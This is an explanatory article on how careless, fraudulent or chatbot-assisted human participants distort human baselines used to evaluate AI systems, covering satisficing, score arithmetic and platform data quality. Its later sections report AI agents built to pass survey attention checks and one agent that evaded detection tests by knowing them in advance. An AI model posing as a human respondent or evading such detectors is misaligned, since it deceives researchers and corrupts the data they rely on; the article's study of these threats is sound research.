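# How careless respondents distort human baselines in AI evaluations

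## Careless answering and the human side of AI comparisons

Researchers often assess an AI system by comparing it with people, and most such comparisons support one of three claims. The first is that people cannot tell the AI's work from a person's, as when readers guess no better than chance whether a person or a program wrote a news story. The second is that people prefer the AI's work, as when patients rate a chatbot's reply to a medical question above a doctor's. The third is that the model beats humans on a test. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), for example, compares how well language models and human participants work out whether "they" in a sentence means one person or several.

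Each of these claims depends on how the human participants answered. Researchers often hire these participants online for a few minutes' work. Some answer without reading, or with as little thought as the task allows, and their answers go into the same average as everyone else's.

### Where the human numbers come from

A human baseline is human participants' result on a task, which researchers compare with an AI system's result. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), for example, tests understanding of implied meaning in Slovene. The team recruited volunteers through social media, e-mailed them the questions and computed each volunteer's accuracy on a 50-item questionnaire for later comparison with the models. When researchers measure preferences, they usually report the win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which judges choose the AI system or its output.

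Human baselines for AI tests need many answers, and it is hard to find enough volunteers to give them. *GAIN* (2026), a test of decisions in which following a rule may not serve the goal, has 1,200 scenarios. Seven people decided each one, so its human baseline took 8,400 decisions. Few research groups could collect that many from colleagues and friends, so researchers turn to crowdworkers, people who do paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) drew its baseline from 480 native speakers on Prolific, 40 for each language. Crowdworkers had already supplied most of the human scores on SuperGLUE, an older set of language tasks, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023). Survey companies sell access to a similar source, the opt-in panel, which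 is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys for rewards rather than being drawn at random from the population.

Universities also have easy access to students. *AwarenessBench* (2026) reports results for 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 engineers. The full test has 14,381 questions, too many for a person to answer, so the team cut it to 153. A participant could finish these within five hours, which is still a long time to concentrate.

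None of these groups represents people in general, but they aren't necessarily more careless. Many Prolific workers have labelled data for AI developers and have an incentive to pay attention, as *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) points out, so they may behave differently from the students preparing for an exam whom they were meant to represent in that study. Many teams also add attention checks, which are questions whose right answer is obvious to anyone who reads them. In *GAIN*, these were dummy scenarios that told the worker which action to select.

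### Careless responding and its forms

Careless responding means answering without enough attention to the question or the instructions. Psychologists also call it inattentive responding or insufficient effort responding. Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, apply the last term to people who complete an assessment without following the instructions, reading the questions or giving thoughtful responses. They add that it occurs in ability tests, which include benchmarks, as well as in opinion surveys. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, define careless responding more narrowly, as answering without regard to the content of the questions. A participant who skims, reading only the opening line of each text before deciding, fits the first definition but not the second, because they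 pay too little attention to the content but still have some regard for it.

The purest form of careless answering is random answering. The score it would get is called the chance level, for example 50% with two options. But truly random answers are rare. Leiner (2019), in *Too Fast, too Straight, too Weird*, calls the label "random responding" somewhat misleading, since people who do not care tend to follow whatever pattern takes the least effort, such as always clicking the first option. *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* adds that people cannot produce a truly random sequence even if they try.

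Straightlining, or giving the same answer throughout, is the easiest pattern to see in the data, but on its own it is weak evidence of carelessness. *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use* notes that similar questions in a row can warrant similar answers. Straightlining is stronger evidence when the researcher has shuffled the texts, because a judge who picks the left-hand text forty times in a row is very unlikely to prefer it every time. Other careless participants vary their answers but follow a fixed sequence down the page, such as 1-2-3-4-5.

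Yea-saying, which survey researchers call acquiescence, is answering "yes" or agreeing whatever the question asks. If the question is "Did a machine write this?" and half the texts come from a machine, a yea-sayer scores 50% by identifying every machine text correctly and mislabeling every human one.

Whether yea-saying counts as careless depends on what the respondent did before answering. Alarcon and Lee (2022), in *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles*, distinguish careless respondents from those with a habitual response style by whether they look at the item. Someone with a response style may at least glance at it, perhaps to see whether its wording is positive or negative, while a careless respondent does not. A column of yeses could come from either. It could also come from someone who half-read each statement and found it plausible enough, a behavior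 that survey researchers have a theory about.

### Satisficing

To satisfice is to give the first answer that seems good enough instead of working out the best one. The word comes from Herbert Simon, who used it for decisions in general. Krosnick and Alwin applied it to surveys in *Satisficing* (1987), and Jon Krosnick developed the theory in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). The theory assumes that answering well takes work, and that some respondents will satisfice when it takes a lot.

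Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, breaks answering a question into four steps. The respondent must interpret the question, search memory for relevant information, combine it into a single judgment, and translate that judgment into one of the available options. A judge deciding which of two replies to a patient is more helpful has to settle what "helpful" means, recall something about the illness or about being ill, weigh the replies against that, and select one.

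In weak satisficing the judge carries out all four steps, but less thoroughly. The judge takes "helpful" in the first sense that comes to mind, stops searching memory early and settles for a rough verdict. In strong satisficing the judge skips the memory search and the weighing. The judge reads the question superficially and looks for a cue in its wording that points to an easily defended answer, and chooses arbitrarily if there is none. Krosnick lists several such shortcuts: taking the first reasonable option, accepting whatever the question asserts, choosing the midpoint of the scale or "don't know", and in the extreme picking at random, which he called "mental coin-flipping" in 1991.

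These are points on a continuum, with careless responding at the far end. *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) describes it as extreme satisficing, in which the respondent gives up thoughtful engagement altogether. Weak satisficers leave a different pattern in the data from people who answer at random. When they read a list of options on a page or screen, they tend to stop at an early one that seems acceptable. In the studies Krosnick reviewed, every order effect found with written options favoured those near the top. A person comparing two chatbot replies on a screen may likewise favour whichever comes first.

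Three conditions make satisficing more likely: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. Roberts and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, give Krosnick's formal version:

probability of satisficing = (a₁ × task difficulty) ÷ (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The a's are weights. The left-hand side isn't a literal probability, since the ratio can exceed one. The formula divides difficulty by the product of ability and motivation, so it predicts that the conditions compound. Making a task twice as hard adds little to the risk for a skilled and interested judge, but a great deal for a tired one who wants to be done.

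Fatigue and question difficulty look like safer predictors of satisficing than interest in the topic. Krosnick and Alwin used the 1980 General Social Survey, in which interviewers asked American adults to rate how important thirteen qualities, such as honesty and good manners, are in a child. They treated flat ratings as a sign of satisficing. Respondents with more education differentiated more between the qualities (a correlation of 0.25), as the theory predicts for ability. Parents differentiated no more than people without children, although the topic presumably matters more to them. The measure is crude, since someone can sincerely think all thirteen qualities are extremely important, but the evidence in Krosnick's later review is similarly uneven. Order effects were mostly stronger among people with limited cognitive skills. One older study found them stronger with harder questions and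 tired respondents, while another found no difference by how much respondents cared about the topic.

These conditions often occur together in comparisons with AI. It is hard to tell which of two competent texts a machine wrote, few participants have practice at it, and crowdworkers paid a fixed fee per task earn more per hour by finishing sooner.

### What careless responding is not

Bad human data also has causes other than carelessness, and they need different remedies. Of these, lack of skill produces results most like those of carelessness. Leiner separates respondents who are unwilling to give a valid answer from those who are unable to because they lack knowledge or understanding. *Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models* describes a model from educational testing that makes the same distinction. The analyst sets a time threshold for each multiple-choice question. A faster answer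 counts as a rapid guess, with a 1/h chance of being right regardless of the person's ability, where h is the number of options. A slower answer counts as a real attempt, and its chance of being right rises with ability.

The model works well where ability is high, because participants who guess then score very differently from those who try. It works less well where nearly everyone fails the task. A diligent judge with no skill at spotting machine text will also score near 50%, and the score alone cannot separate that judge from one who never looked. Response times help somewhat, but a participant who checks a phone for a minute and then clicks at random will pass the time threshold. It is more informative to test whether participants do better when they try harder. Better pay or a shorter session should improve the answers of participants who were unwilling to make an effort, but not of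 those who lack the skill. The fault may also lie in the question. Maddox and Zumbo (2026) argue for treating unexpected responses as a source of insight into a test's content and design, instead of following the common practice of detecting and deleting them.

Honest lapses are harder to separate from careless responding. A conscientious participant can misread one item in fifty, and Ertuna and colleagues cite evidence that a person's attention rises and falls over a survey. Some definitions include such lapses. *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting*, for example, counts unintentional as well as intentional inattention. The two may affect the data differently. In a dissertation on personality questionnaires, Kupffer told one group of participants to respond carelessly and distracted another. The group told to be careless differed from the control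 group on every index except completion time, while the distracted group was mostly indistinguishable from the controls. This suggests that a passing distraction affects the data much less than deliberate carelessness does, and that the usual indices would not detect it.

Identity fraud differs from careless answering, because a person who poses as a nurse to enter a study for nurses may still read every word and answer with care. Applied Clinical Trials' *Anticipating Careless Responders in Survey Design and Analysis* notes that the definition of careless responding assumes respondents who are qualified to be in the sample. Tools for detecting careless answers also work poorly against deception. Leiner tested several indicators that need no extra questions, including completion time, and found that they could not detect deliberate faking.

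An AI-assisted response is an answer that a human participant produced wholly or partly with a chatbot. Like random clicking, it may be a way to save effort, but it can have the opposite effect on the score. Random clicking pulls a human baseline down towards the chance level, while pasting the questions into a capable model may raise it. The participant may also pass the attention checks without reading the instructions, because the model can follow them. The researcher then treats the chatbot's answers as human and is in effect comparing one AI system with another.

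### A judge who reads everything and still has no idea

A judge might read two texts in full, have no idea which one a machine wrote, and name the more fluent one as the machine's. This is not careless by Bowling and colleagues' definition, because the judge followed the instructions and read the material. It is not fraud or a lapse either. If a second look would have revealed a giveaway, such as an invented quotation, the judge stopped early, which is weak satisficing. If there was nothing more to find, or the judge would not have recognised it, fluency was the best available evidence and the problem is lack of skill.

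The answer also has different consequences from a coin toss. Because fluency is a property of the texts, many judges may rely on it at once. It is then a shared shortcut, a simple cue that many low-effort judges use alike, though this example shows that a hard-working judge can fall back on it too. If the machine's texts really are more fluent, judges who link fluency with machines will score above chance and those who link it with human authors will score below chance, and neither result will look like inattention.

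If the question were "Which text do you prefer?", the same choice would be a good answer, because fluency is a legitimate reason to like a text. A second judge who skimmed two lines of each text and chose for the same reason would have given that answer too. The data file would show the same choice for both judges, with at most a difference in how long they took.

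## How careless answers change a reported result

The effect of careless answers on a result depends on how many there are and what they would score by themselves. Suppose a study collects 1,000 answers to two-option questions, and people who pay attention get 70% right. If participants gave 300 of those answers without regard to the content, about 150 of the 300 are correct by luck, and 490 of the 700 attentive answers are correct. The total is about 640, so the researchers report an accuracy of about 64%.

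For any careless share c and chance level g, the calculation is:

observed score = (1 − c) × attentive score + c × g

Here c is a share of answers, not of people, because some people are careless for only part of a study. *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023) describes respondents who begin by answering accurately, stop paying attention at some item and stay careless until the end. If someone gives up halfway through, half of their answers count toward c.

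Subtracting g from both sides gives a version that is easier to use:

observed score − g = (1 − c) × (attentive score − g)

Random answers multiply the distance between the score and chance by 1 − c. In the example, the distance shrinks from 20 points to 14.

It therefore takes a great deal of random answering to hide a real ability. Random answers would lower 70% accuracy to 52% only if c were 90%, because the distance from chance would have to shrink from 20 points to 2. So a critic who argues that people can spot the machine's text 70% of the time, and that careless crowdworkers hid this in a study reporting 52%, must believe that nine in ten answers were random. An easy comparison in the same study can test this, because careless judges would fail that one too.

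Benchmark comparisons are more sensitive to careless answers. On a test with four options, if attentive people score 90% and the share of careless respondents, c, is 20%, random guessing by the careless group brings the observed human score to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 25% = 77%. A model that scores 85% then appears to beat people by eight points, although it is five points behind the attentive ones. A c of just under 8% would be enough to lower the human score to 85%. Attentive people score far above chance, so each careless answer lowers the human average a lot, and a gap of only a few points decides whether the model appears to beat people.

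The same arithmetic applies to preferences, even though they have no right answer, because a judge who picks at random chooses each side half the time. If attentive judges favour the AI's text in 60% of their choices and 30% of all answers are random, the observed win rate is 57%. If half of all answers are random, the AI still wins, but its win rate falls to 55%.

Random answers cannot move the result past the chance level in any of these cases. A small study may land on the wrong side of 50% by luck, but there must be another cause when accuracy is reliably below chance, as it was for readers with ChatGPT's poems.

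### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

A smaller difference also takes more answers to detect. The number needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of the difference. Random answers multiply the difference by 1 − c, so the number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − c)². It doubles when c is about 30% and quadruples when c is 50%.

A study needs about 195 independent answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference at the usual 5% significance level. If 30% of the answers are random, the observed split will be nearer 57–43, and the study will need about 400 answers. Researchers who can identify the careless answers could instead collect 280, discard 84 and have enough left. Real screening is less exact, but Ertuna and colleagues cite a finding that removing inattentive participants raised statistical power by 5 to 7 percentage points, even though it made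 the sample smaller.

If a study doesn't collect enough answers to make up for the careless ones, it will often find no significant difference where one exists. Suppose judges identify the machine's text in 54 of 100 pairs. This doesn't differ significantly from guessing, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 64%, so the judges could have no ability or a fair amount. If 30% of the answers were random, the top of that interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 70% on the attentive answers. It would be accurate to report that the study found no significant difference, but this wouldn't show that people cannot tell the difference.

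To support the second statement, researchers can use an equivalence test. They first set a margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter, such as five percentage points either side of 50%. They then check whether the 90% confidence interval for accuracy lies wholly between 45% and 55%. If it does, the data rule out both an accuracy of 45% or lower and one of 55% or higher, so the researchers can conclude that accuracy is within the margin. With 100 answers, the interval extends about eight points each way, so the study could not pass even if judges scored exactly 50%. With 1,000 answers, a score of 51% would pass.

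The equivalence test accounts for small samples but not for careless answers, which make it easier to pass. If attentive judges score 56% and half of all answers are random, the expected score is 53%. A study that observes 53% in 2,000 answers would pass the test for accuracy within five points of chance, even though attentive judges score six points above chance. One remedy is to shrink the margin by the same factor as careless answers shrink the effect. If c is 30%, a five-point margin for attentive judges becomes 3.5 points for the observed score, and the study again needs about twice as many answers. This requires an estimate of c, which few studies can make precisely, but even a rough estimate is better than assuming that c is zero.

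Random answers make it harder to show that people can tell AI output from human output, and easier to claim that they can't. A researcher who finds that people can tell the difference, despite some careless participants, has if anything understated how well they can.

### Careless answers that are not random

Careless answers are rarely random, so they often don't score at chance. The formula still works if we replace g with b, the score the careless answers would get by themselves. Unlike g, b can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

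Yea-saying can raise the reported accuracy. If machines wrote four-fifths of the texts, a judge who calls every text machine-written scores 80%. If attentive judges score 70% and these yea-sayers give 30% of the answers, the careless answers raise the observed accuracy from 70% to 73%.

The table shows the same effect for preferences. Attentive judges choose the AI's text 60% of the time, and 30% of all answers are careless.

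| What the careless judges do | How often they choose the AI's text (b) | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 50% | 57% |
| Pick the first text, in shuffled order | 50% | 57% |
| Pick the first text, and the AI's always comes first | 100% | 72% |
| Pick the first text, and the AI's always comes second | 0% | 42% |
| Pick the longer text, and the AI's is longer in 90% of pairs | 90% | 69% |
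| Pick the longer text, and the AI's is longer in 20% of pairs | 20% | 48% |

In two of the six rows, the AI loses a comparison that it wins among attentive judges. Shuffling the order of the texts removes the bias from judges who pick the first one, because their answers become random. It doesn't help with judges who pick the longer text, because a text's length doesn't depend on its position. Collecting more answers only narrows the confidence interval around 69% or 48%, which makes the wrong number look more certain.

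Respondents who share a shortcut can push accuracy below chance in the same way. Suppose 70% of answers come from attentive judges, who identify the machine's text 55% of the time, and 30% come from people who assume the more fluent text is the human one. If the machine's text is more fluent in 90% of pairs, the second group is right 10% of the time, and the observed accuracy is 41.5%.

The study itself can also suggest a shortcut. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes a common type of carelessness in which respondents form an expectation from the instructions or the first few questions and answer accordingly. Judges who read in the introduction that AI writing has become remarkably good might immediately decide that the better text is the AI's. Because all the judges read the same introduction, their errors would be in the same direction.

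### When everyone tries a little less

So far each answer has been either attentive or careless, but much low effort lies in between. Suppose everyone taking the four-option test reads each question once, quickly, and this lowers their score from 90% to 77%. No one has answered at random, so c is zero, yet the score is the same as when 20% of answers were random. It would also be the same if 77% was the best the participants could do. The formula can't distinguish these cases because it has one observed number and at least two unknowns. If a model scores between 77% and 90%, the claim that it beats people at their best is true only if 77% was the limit of their ability.

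Partial effort seems to be common. In *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures* (2023), Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues gave 386 online participants several psychiatric questionnaires, then a task in which they had to learn by trial and error which of three options paid out most often. The questionnaires included statements that almost no attentive person would endorse. Eighty-five participants (22%) endorsed at least one, but only 26 (7%) performed no better than chance on the task. So at least 59 people were careless on the questionnaires but did better than chance on the task. Some may have found the task more interesting.

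Careless participants who do better than guessing may still do worse than attentive ones. Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026), in *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health*, asked people which of two squares contained more dots. The program made the task easier for those who performed poorly, which kept everyone's accuracy similar. People who had endorsed absurd statements, such as one about rearranging the furniture for the arrival of magical beans, ended up with a considerably easier task than the others. On a benchmark, where the questions don't adapt, they would presumably have scored lower than the others.

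### Evidence from surveys

Surveys give good reason to doubt that bad data from online platforms is just noise that a larger sample would cancel out. *New principles and new paths needed for online research in mental health* acknowledges that researchers used to excuse it this way. If they were right, the only value of b worth considering would be the chance level.

The clearest evidence on averages comes from a Pew Research Center study, *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020), which analysed more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. The researchers classed respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, repeatedly gave written answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything. These criteria capture some fraud as well as carelessness. Bogus respondents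 made up 4% to 7% of the samples from opt-in panels and a crowdsourcing platform. Among them, 78% approved of President Trump's performance and 84% approved of Obamacare, although few Americans would sincerely approve of both.

Part of that is circular, since approving of everything was one of the criteria. But Kennedy and colleagues also looked at the results without the people who approved of everything. Among the rest, 80% of those who had taken the survey more than once approved of Obamacare, as did 71% of those who had given several irrelevant written answers. A reputable poll at about the same time found 50% support.

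The effect on the results was small, but larger than random answering would produce. In the crowdsourced sample, 37% of all respondents thought the country was heading in the right direction, against 33% once the researchers removed the bogus 7%. If those 7% had picked between the two answers at random, they would have raised the figure by about one point. To raise it by four, roughly nine in ten of them must have chosen "right direction". In the opt-in panels, removing bogus respondents lowered the figure by two points. Results for questions without an obviously positive answer, such as party affiliation, hardly changed.

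A follow-up experiment shuffled the order of the options, and yea-sayers still sought out the positive one. Shuffling would therefore not protect a study that asks people to rate a chatbot's reply as helpful or unhelpful. If participants rate only the chatbot, yea-sayers inflate its score. If they also rate a doctor's reply, yea-sayers inflate both scores and shrink the difference between them.

Ertuna and colleagues found a similar tilt toward agreement among 1,112 Turkish university students who filled in a paper questionnaire on sustainable development. One item told them to choose "Neutral". Of the 126 who didn't, 96.8% chose "Agree" or "Strongly agree". This figure overstates how common it is for careless students to agree regardless of the question, because those who ticked the midpoint for every item passed the check and weren't counted. Still, if the students who failed had ticked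 at random, only half of them would have chosen one of the two "agree" options.

Removing the 126 students made little difference to the average scores. It had more effect on reliability, the degree to which a scale's items give consistent results. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of reliability, rose from 0.70 to 0.77 on the economy subscale, which includes items with reversed wording, and barely changed on the society subscale, which has none. Reversed items reveal the inconsistency of yea-sayers, who agree with both a statement and its opposite. Correlations with two related questionnaires, a test of the scale's validity, rose from 0.35 to 0.38 and from 0.29 to 0.32, but these changes weren't statistically significant. Overall, carelessness at this level, about 11%, had little effect on the results of a carefully built scale.

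Careless answers can distort correlations much more than that, and in either direction. Kam (2019), in *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure*, explains that people who answer at random weaken the correlations between items, while people who give the same answer throughout strengthen them. Enough people of the second kind can even reverse a correlation. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, gave participants 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On two other platforms, answers to most pairs were negatively correlated, as they should be. On Mechanical Turk, more than 96% of the pairs were positively correlated, so people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite. Welz, Archimbaud and Alfons (2024), in *How much carelessness is too much?*,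 derived the bias mathematically and found that a correlation's sign can flip when only 5% of respondents are careless, although the size of the bias depends on the type of carelessness.

Random answers can also create a false correlation when one of the questions is about something rare. Most people report few symptoms of mania, so someone who answers at random gets an unusually high score. In the study by Zorowitz and colleagues, attentive participants averaged 3.9 on a mania scale, while careless ones averaged 10.2. Screening reduced the share of the sample that reached the clinical cut-off from 13% to 4%, close to the 5% that the researchers expected from population studies. Because careless participants also tend to do badly on tasks, mania would have appeared to impair learning in the unscreened data. A larger sample makes this mistake more likely because the false correlation remains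 and is easier to detect.

The same thing could happen in a study of AI detection that asked participants whether they had ever trained a language model. Suppose 2% of the attentive participants have, and 10% of all participants answer at random. Nearly three-quarters of those who say "yes" would be careless, and their guesses would make it look as if experience with language models doesn't help people recognise text the models write.

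Carelessness can also distort confidence ratings. Sarna and colleagues found that inattentive participants were more confident in their decisions than attentive ones, averaging 0.65 against 0.54. Careless judges in an AI study could therefore make people in general look confidently wrong. The inattentive participants also reported more obsessive-compulsive symptoms, many of which are rare, and this helped to produce a correlation of 0.28 between symptoms and confidence. The correlation fell to 0.16 when they were excluded, and to 0.11 after a further correction for yea-saying. The 95% confidence interval for the last figure is −0.05 to 0.27, so the data are consistent with no correlation and with one almost as large as the original.

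Researchers dispute whether a real association remains. Gillan, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling biases in responding from substantive effects in computational psychiatry*, reanalysed the same data with depression, age and sex in the model, and the association remained after both corrections. They also cited a study of unpaid volunteers in which the association appeared even though fewer than 1% were inattentive. Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026), in *Reply to Gillan et al*, argued that adjusting for depression can create a false correlation, and that the volunteer study used only one trap question to detect inattentive people. They estimate that one such question catches 39% of them.

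## Who answers online studies

Published estimates of the share of online participants who give unusable answers range from almost none to 97%. Much of that variation comes from differences between platforms, and much of the rest from what each research team counted as an unusable answer.

### The Mechanical Turk dispute

The highest estimate of invalid respondents comes from Webb and Tangney (2022), in *Too Good to Be True*. They recruited 529 participants on Mechanical Turk for a study with a mental-health questionnaire and judged only 14 (2.6%) to be valid. They blamed bots, programs that fill in surveys automatically, and described the 14 as the only human beings in the sample.

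Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, object to counting all 529 people, because 373 of them never completed the questionnaire and so could not have spoiled its results. Of those 373, 193 were ineligible, 136 failed a quiz about the consent form and 44 gave up partway. Failing the quiz does not show that someone is a bot, since people who take part in person often misunderstand consent forms too. Of the remaining 156 people, 16 (about 10%) failed the attention checks. In-person studies have reported failure rates of 14% to 28% on similar checks, depending on how motivated the participants were.

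Fourteen out of 156 is still only 9%, but most of the other exclusions came from two rules that Cuskley and Sulik consider unsound. Webb and Tangney rejected 47 people for their total completion time, which is weak evidence by itself because a slow participant may have opened the page and started much later. They rejected another 77 for odd, contradictory or repeated answers to open questions, such as a request for ten sentences on "Who are you?" But two people in their early twenties may both write that they will buy a car because they both plan to.

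Cuskley and Sulik also think the study's design produced much of the bad data. They estimate that the study paid about $6 for up to 50 minutes of work, when online surveys should take 20 minutes at most, and they suspect that bored participants rushed. Webb and Tangney also recruited directly from Mechanical Turk, which Cuskley and Sulik compare to giving a job to the first people who answer a classified ad. *Too Anecdotal to Be True?*, a separate reply, also blames the study's design and recruitment. Neither reply shows that the platform is reliable, and Cuskley and Sulik cite an estimate that about 40% of unfiltered Mechanical Turk workers give unacceptable data.

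Kay's experiment with contradictory statements helps to separate these explanations. The survey was short and paid $1.15 on every platform, so a long, badly paid task cannot explain the differences between them. On Mechanical Turk, 48% of participants tended to answer opposite statements the same way, compared with 1% on CloudResearch's Connect and none on Prolific.

Unfiltered recruitment is a better explanation, but the usual filter hardly helped. Kay recruited another 600 Mechanical Turk workers who had each completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95%, and 43% of them gave similar answers to opposite items. Three common checks for carelessness removed 61% of this group, compared with 47% of the unfiltered one. Even after these removals, a quarter of the contradictory pairs were still positively correlated. Requesters had evidently been approving careless work for years,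 so a high approval rate was weak evidence that someone answered carefully.

### Bots or people

Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026) ran four studies over five years on Mechanical Turk, Lucid and other recruitment platforms. In *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, they traced most of the bad data to fraudulent human users outside the United States.

*The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes how researchers tested whether poor survey data came from bots or people. In their best-known test, they showed respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as the eggplant, which Indians call brinjal. Of the respondents with a history of poor data, 96% gave the Indian names. A simple survey script could not name a picture, and a program built to pass as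 American would have no reason to choose "brinjal". The same respondents said "yes" more often than "no", and they guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, which is a well-known human bias. When a survey looked as if a bot had filled it in, the researchers invited the respondent to a video interview and found a person, often one who spoke little English. They also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker accounts.

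The interviews cover only those who agreed to appear, and someone running a bot would presumably decline. The researchers also have a commercial interest, since one of them, Leib Litman, co-founded CloudResearch, which sells access to screened participants. But other evidence supports their conclusion. *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* traced a wave of suspected bots in 2018 to people abroad who had disguised their location. Kay asked participants whether they were a large language model, and 27% of the unfiltered Mechanical Turk workers answered "English", apparently because they thought the question was about the language they spoke. Another 37% said "yes", while everyone on Connect said "no".

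Questions meant to identify foreign workers miss many of them. For *Anomalous responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, O'Brochta and Parikh surveyed Indian workers and found that 26% passed such questions.

When comparing people with AI, it matters whether a bad answer comes from a bored American or from someone who cannot read the text. A person with little English would lower the human score even if they tried, and higher pay would not help because they lack the skill for the task.

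### Failure rates by platform

Comparisons between platforms mostly agree on the ranking but give very different rates. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) counted participants as low quality if their answers were only noise. Participants from Prolific and CloudResearch passed more attention checks and followed instructions better than those from Mechanical Turk, the survey company Qualtrics or a pool of undergraduates. Students are therefore not a safe standard for judging paid workers. Kay notes that, assuming the same base pay, Douglas and colleagues spent $4.36 for each good respondent on Mechanical Turk and $1.90 on Prolific, so Mechanical Turk was more expensive despite its lower asking price.

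Two newer comparisons looked for AI agents, programs that can complete a survey by themselves. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, counted anyone who failed at least one of five tests, for example by typing in a way that people normally don't. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and used an automated check for agents.

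| Study | What counted as failure | Mechanical Turk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and colleagues | Contributing only noise | 74% | Lower on Prolific and CloudResearch |
| Kay | Answering opposite statements alike | 48% unfiltered, 43% with experienced, approved workers | 1% on Connect, 0% on Prolific |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing at least one of five tests for AI | 41% | 6% on Prolific, 11% on Connect, 9% to 20% on four other platforms |
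| Gordon and colleagues | Triggering the check for AI agents | 11% to 16% | 1% or less |

None of these percentages can be used directly as the careless share c. A participant who satisfices could pass every test in the table. Kay's measure would also miss someone who answers a personality questionnaire honestly and then clicks through forty pairs of poems. The table is more useful for choosing where to recruit than for correcting a score.

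The two AI comparisons differ on Mechanical Turk, probably because Zhang and colleagues' tests also flag some humans. Their typing test alone flagged 37% of Mechanical Turk workers, and they acknowledge that a person who looks up answers or pastes text could fail it. Gordon and colleagues found that the responses they flagged looked more like the output of older survey scripts than of modern AI. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while chatbots that took the same survey did better than humans on nearly every measure.

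Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, according to the service's *Closure FAQs* (2026). The dispute now bears mainly on older results, including the many human scores on language tests that researchers collected there. Discounting all of those scores equally would be wrong. Cuskley and Sulik report that screening services greatly reduced the share of bad responses, and Kay allows that data from many years ago may have been better. A reader of an old baseline therefore needs to know when the researchers collected it and how they chose the workers.

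### AI agents posing as people

The newer dispute is about AI that answers in place of a person. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, according to the abstract reprinted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). He concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a person.

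Critics accept that an agent can complete a survey but doubt that many do. Litman compared Westwood's test to taking money from a piggy bank and the real task to robbing a bank vault, because an agent must first get into a study on a guarded platform. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that platforms such as Prolific track each participant's identity, device and behavior across studies, so an agent would have to build and maintain a believable history. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their letter, and two of its five authors have worked for or advised Prolific.

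Prolific also funded the study by Gordon and colleagues and built the detector used in it. In a pilot test, the detector identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify the findings because Prolific has not released the tool.

In a check from outside the company, Zhang and colleagues first gave their survey to 211 people in person, and 2.4% of them failed at least one of the five tests. Several other tests they tried caught more than 16% of real people, so without this step they might have mistaken hard questions for good AI detectors. The 6% failure rate on Prolific was not significantly higher than the in-person rate, although with 200 participants a small number of agents could have gone unnoticed.

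A sophisticated agent might pass all five tests. Zhang and colleagues invited experts to build agents that could, and the survey detected every agent whose designer did not know the tests. One designer knew the tests fully, and that designer's agent escaped detection. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run in a study that paid $1. The researchers reasonably conclude that nobody would make money this way, but many human baselines pay far more than $1. Someone running the same agent on a benchmark that pays specialists $50 for an hour's work would still make a profit.

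Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that response-time patterns in one of their own Prolific datasets pointed to bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* they concede that a critic, Chetverikov, convincingly showed these patterns to be insufficient evidence. They maintain their warning because they could build bots that completed three typical behavioral experiments. This again shows that bots can complete such studies, but doesn't establish how often they do.

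### People who use a chatbot

Real people can also ask a chatbot for some of their answers. Identity checks don't prevent this, and early estimates of how many people did it were high. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had Mechanical Turk workers summarize abstracts. Using keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. In a second summarization study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), the estimate was about 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use a language model and making it less convenient, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half.

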